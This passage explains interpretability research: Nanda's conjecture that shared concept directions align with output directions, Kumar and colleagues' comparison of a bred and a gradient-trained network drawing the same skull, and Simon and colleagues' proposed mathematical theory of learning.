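Nanda's example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model retrieves the fact that he played basketball, along with other facts about him, before the text shows which one it will need. Many later circuits might use that fact, and the names of other players should lead to the same concept, so it is efficient to have one direction for basketball that every circuit can read. A shared direction has no such advantage when only one circuit reads what another writes, and Nanda thinks those two might use a direction of their own.

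The circuits could use any direction to represent basketball, provided they all used the same one. Nanda calls this a coordination problem. Only a small fraction of the circuits are active on any one prompt, and the training update may push them towards a fairly arbitrary direction. But sometimes the model has to output the word "basketball", and the network's last step assigns that word a particular direction. Nanda suggests that pushes towards this direction add up over many prompts, while pushes towards other directions cancel out.

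Even a slight bias could be enough. If 10,000 updates each push one unit in a random direction, the total is usually around 100 units. If each update also pushes 0.05 units towards the output direction, those small pushes add up to 500 units.

This is still a conjecture. Nanda calls it "another hypothesis" and says other arrangements are conceivable. The link with output words may also have a simpler cause, since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output.

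To test the conjecture, researchers would need to identify the shared directions without the J-lens, perhaps by averaging a model's activity over many texts about the same concept. They could then check, at successive points in training, whether those directions gradually turn towards the output directions. The directions for concepts that many circuits use should turn further than those for concepts that only one circuit uses. Researchers could also train several small models from the same starting weights, giving the words different fixed output directions in each model. If Nanda is right, the format in the middle layers should differ between the models to match their output directions.

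Nanda's reasoning should apply to other large language models too, but his own replication gives it mixed support. He and two colleagues looked for the J-space in Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on prompts in several languages, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy. Nanda thinks the failures could come from experimental error or from Qwen being a weaker model.

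### One picture from two very different networks

The parts of a network can work together without being neatly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. The site showed 15 images at a time, a visitor picked the ones they liked, and the software produced altered versions of the networks that generated them. One line of descent led to the skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the same architecture new random weights and training it with gradient descent to copy the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

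Because the input is a position, the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as an image. In the bred network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, whereas changing single weights in the trained network only distorted the picture.

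Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured because it handles one regularity, the skull's symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. They also call it entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. The disorder remained when they looked at other directions, in case single neurons were the wrong units.

Gradient descent adjusted all of the trained network's parts at once, and they work together well enough to draw a perfect skull. Much of how the bred network works can be described in one sentence: it represents a face once and uses that representation for both sides. There may be no comparably short description of the trained network. We therefore can't infer from a model's coherent answers that its parts fit together in a way anyone could briefly explain. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a related point, that two representations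 can be equivalent to an observer and still respond differently to interventions.

Kumar and colleagues think the difference comes from the order of learning. Among the bred skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start. An earlier study used Picbreeder's evolutionary software to evolve particular target images, and it also produced bloated networks, so the cause may be the fixed target rather than gradient descent. Language models could have a similar problem because they are trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time. A model that hasn't yet learned arithmetic properly may develop a separate, makeshift version of it for calculus.

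The evidence that this happens in language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten in all three attempts. GPT-4 got such questions right, but we can't tell from its answers whether it learned one general way of counting or several separate ways that all work. Evidence from inside models is mixed. The partial rules that models use for sums look fractured, while the successful swap of France for China suggests that at least some concepts are unified.

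The skull experiment is also limited because its network draws only one picture, so it gains little from learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks on many skulls to see whether the pieces become unified. They also mention grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples later learns the general rule. Some researchers think the network may remove the memorised parts during grokking, but nobody knows how often that happens in large models.

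Simon and colleagues review evidence that a network's organisation depends less on the chance details of its training than the two skulls suggest. Networks with different starting weights, architectures and even kinds of data often develop similar representations, and the similarity tends to increase as models get larger and better. However, the results depend on how researchers measure similarity, and two networks might also resemble each other because both are disorganised in similar ways.

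### A possible theory of learning

Simon and colleagues predict that a mathematical theory of training will emerge, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe averages and other broad properties of a network, much as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Parts of it are already useful. For example, theorists have worked out how to scale a network so that the best learning rate for a small model also suits a much wider one. Researchers can measure every weight and every step of training, so Simon and colleagues think the obstacle to the theory is complexity, not lack of access.

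They expect the theory to help interpretability by testing the field's assumptions. Researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions, that circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that each matters for only a few inputs, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. A theory could show when these assumptions hold. The last assumption matters most for coherence. If a theory could predict from the data and the training procedure whether a network would build its computations from reusable parts, it would predict the difference between the two skull networks.

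The theory would also explain how mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues compare its role to that of evolution in biology. Evolution explains why a heart's valves and muscles suit each other, but physiologists still had to examine hearts to learn how they pump. Similarly, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they want it to work with interpretability.

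Sceptics point out that decades of work have not produced such a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that theorists have only recently had so much to measure in large networks, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. They expect a theory of whole language models to take a long time, and hope that theories of smaller pieces will be useful in the meantime. *From Approximation to Emergence*, published three months later, treats deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. On that view, one theory might explain how attention heads come to work in pairs and another might explain how a whole network comes to use a common format, with no single theory underlying both.
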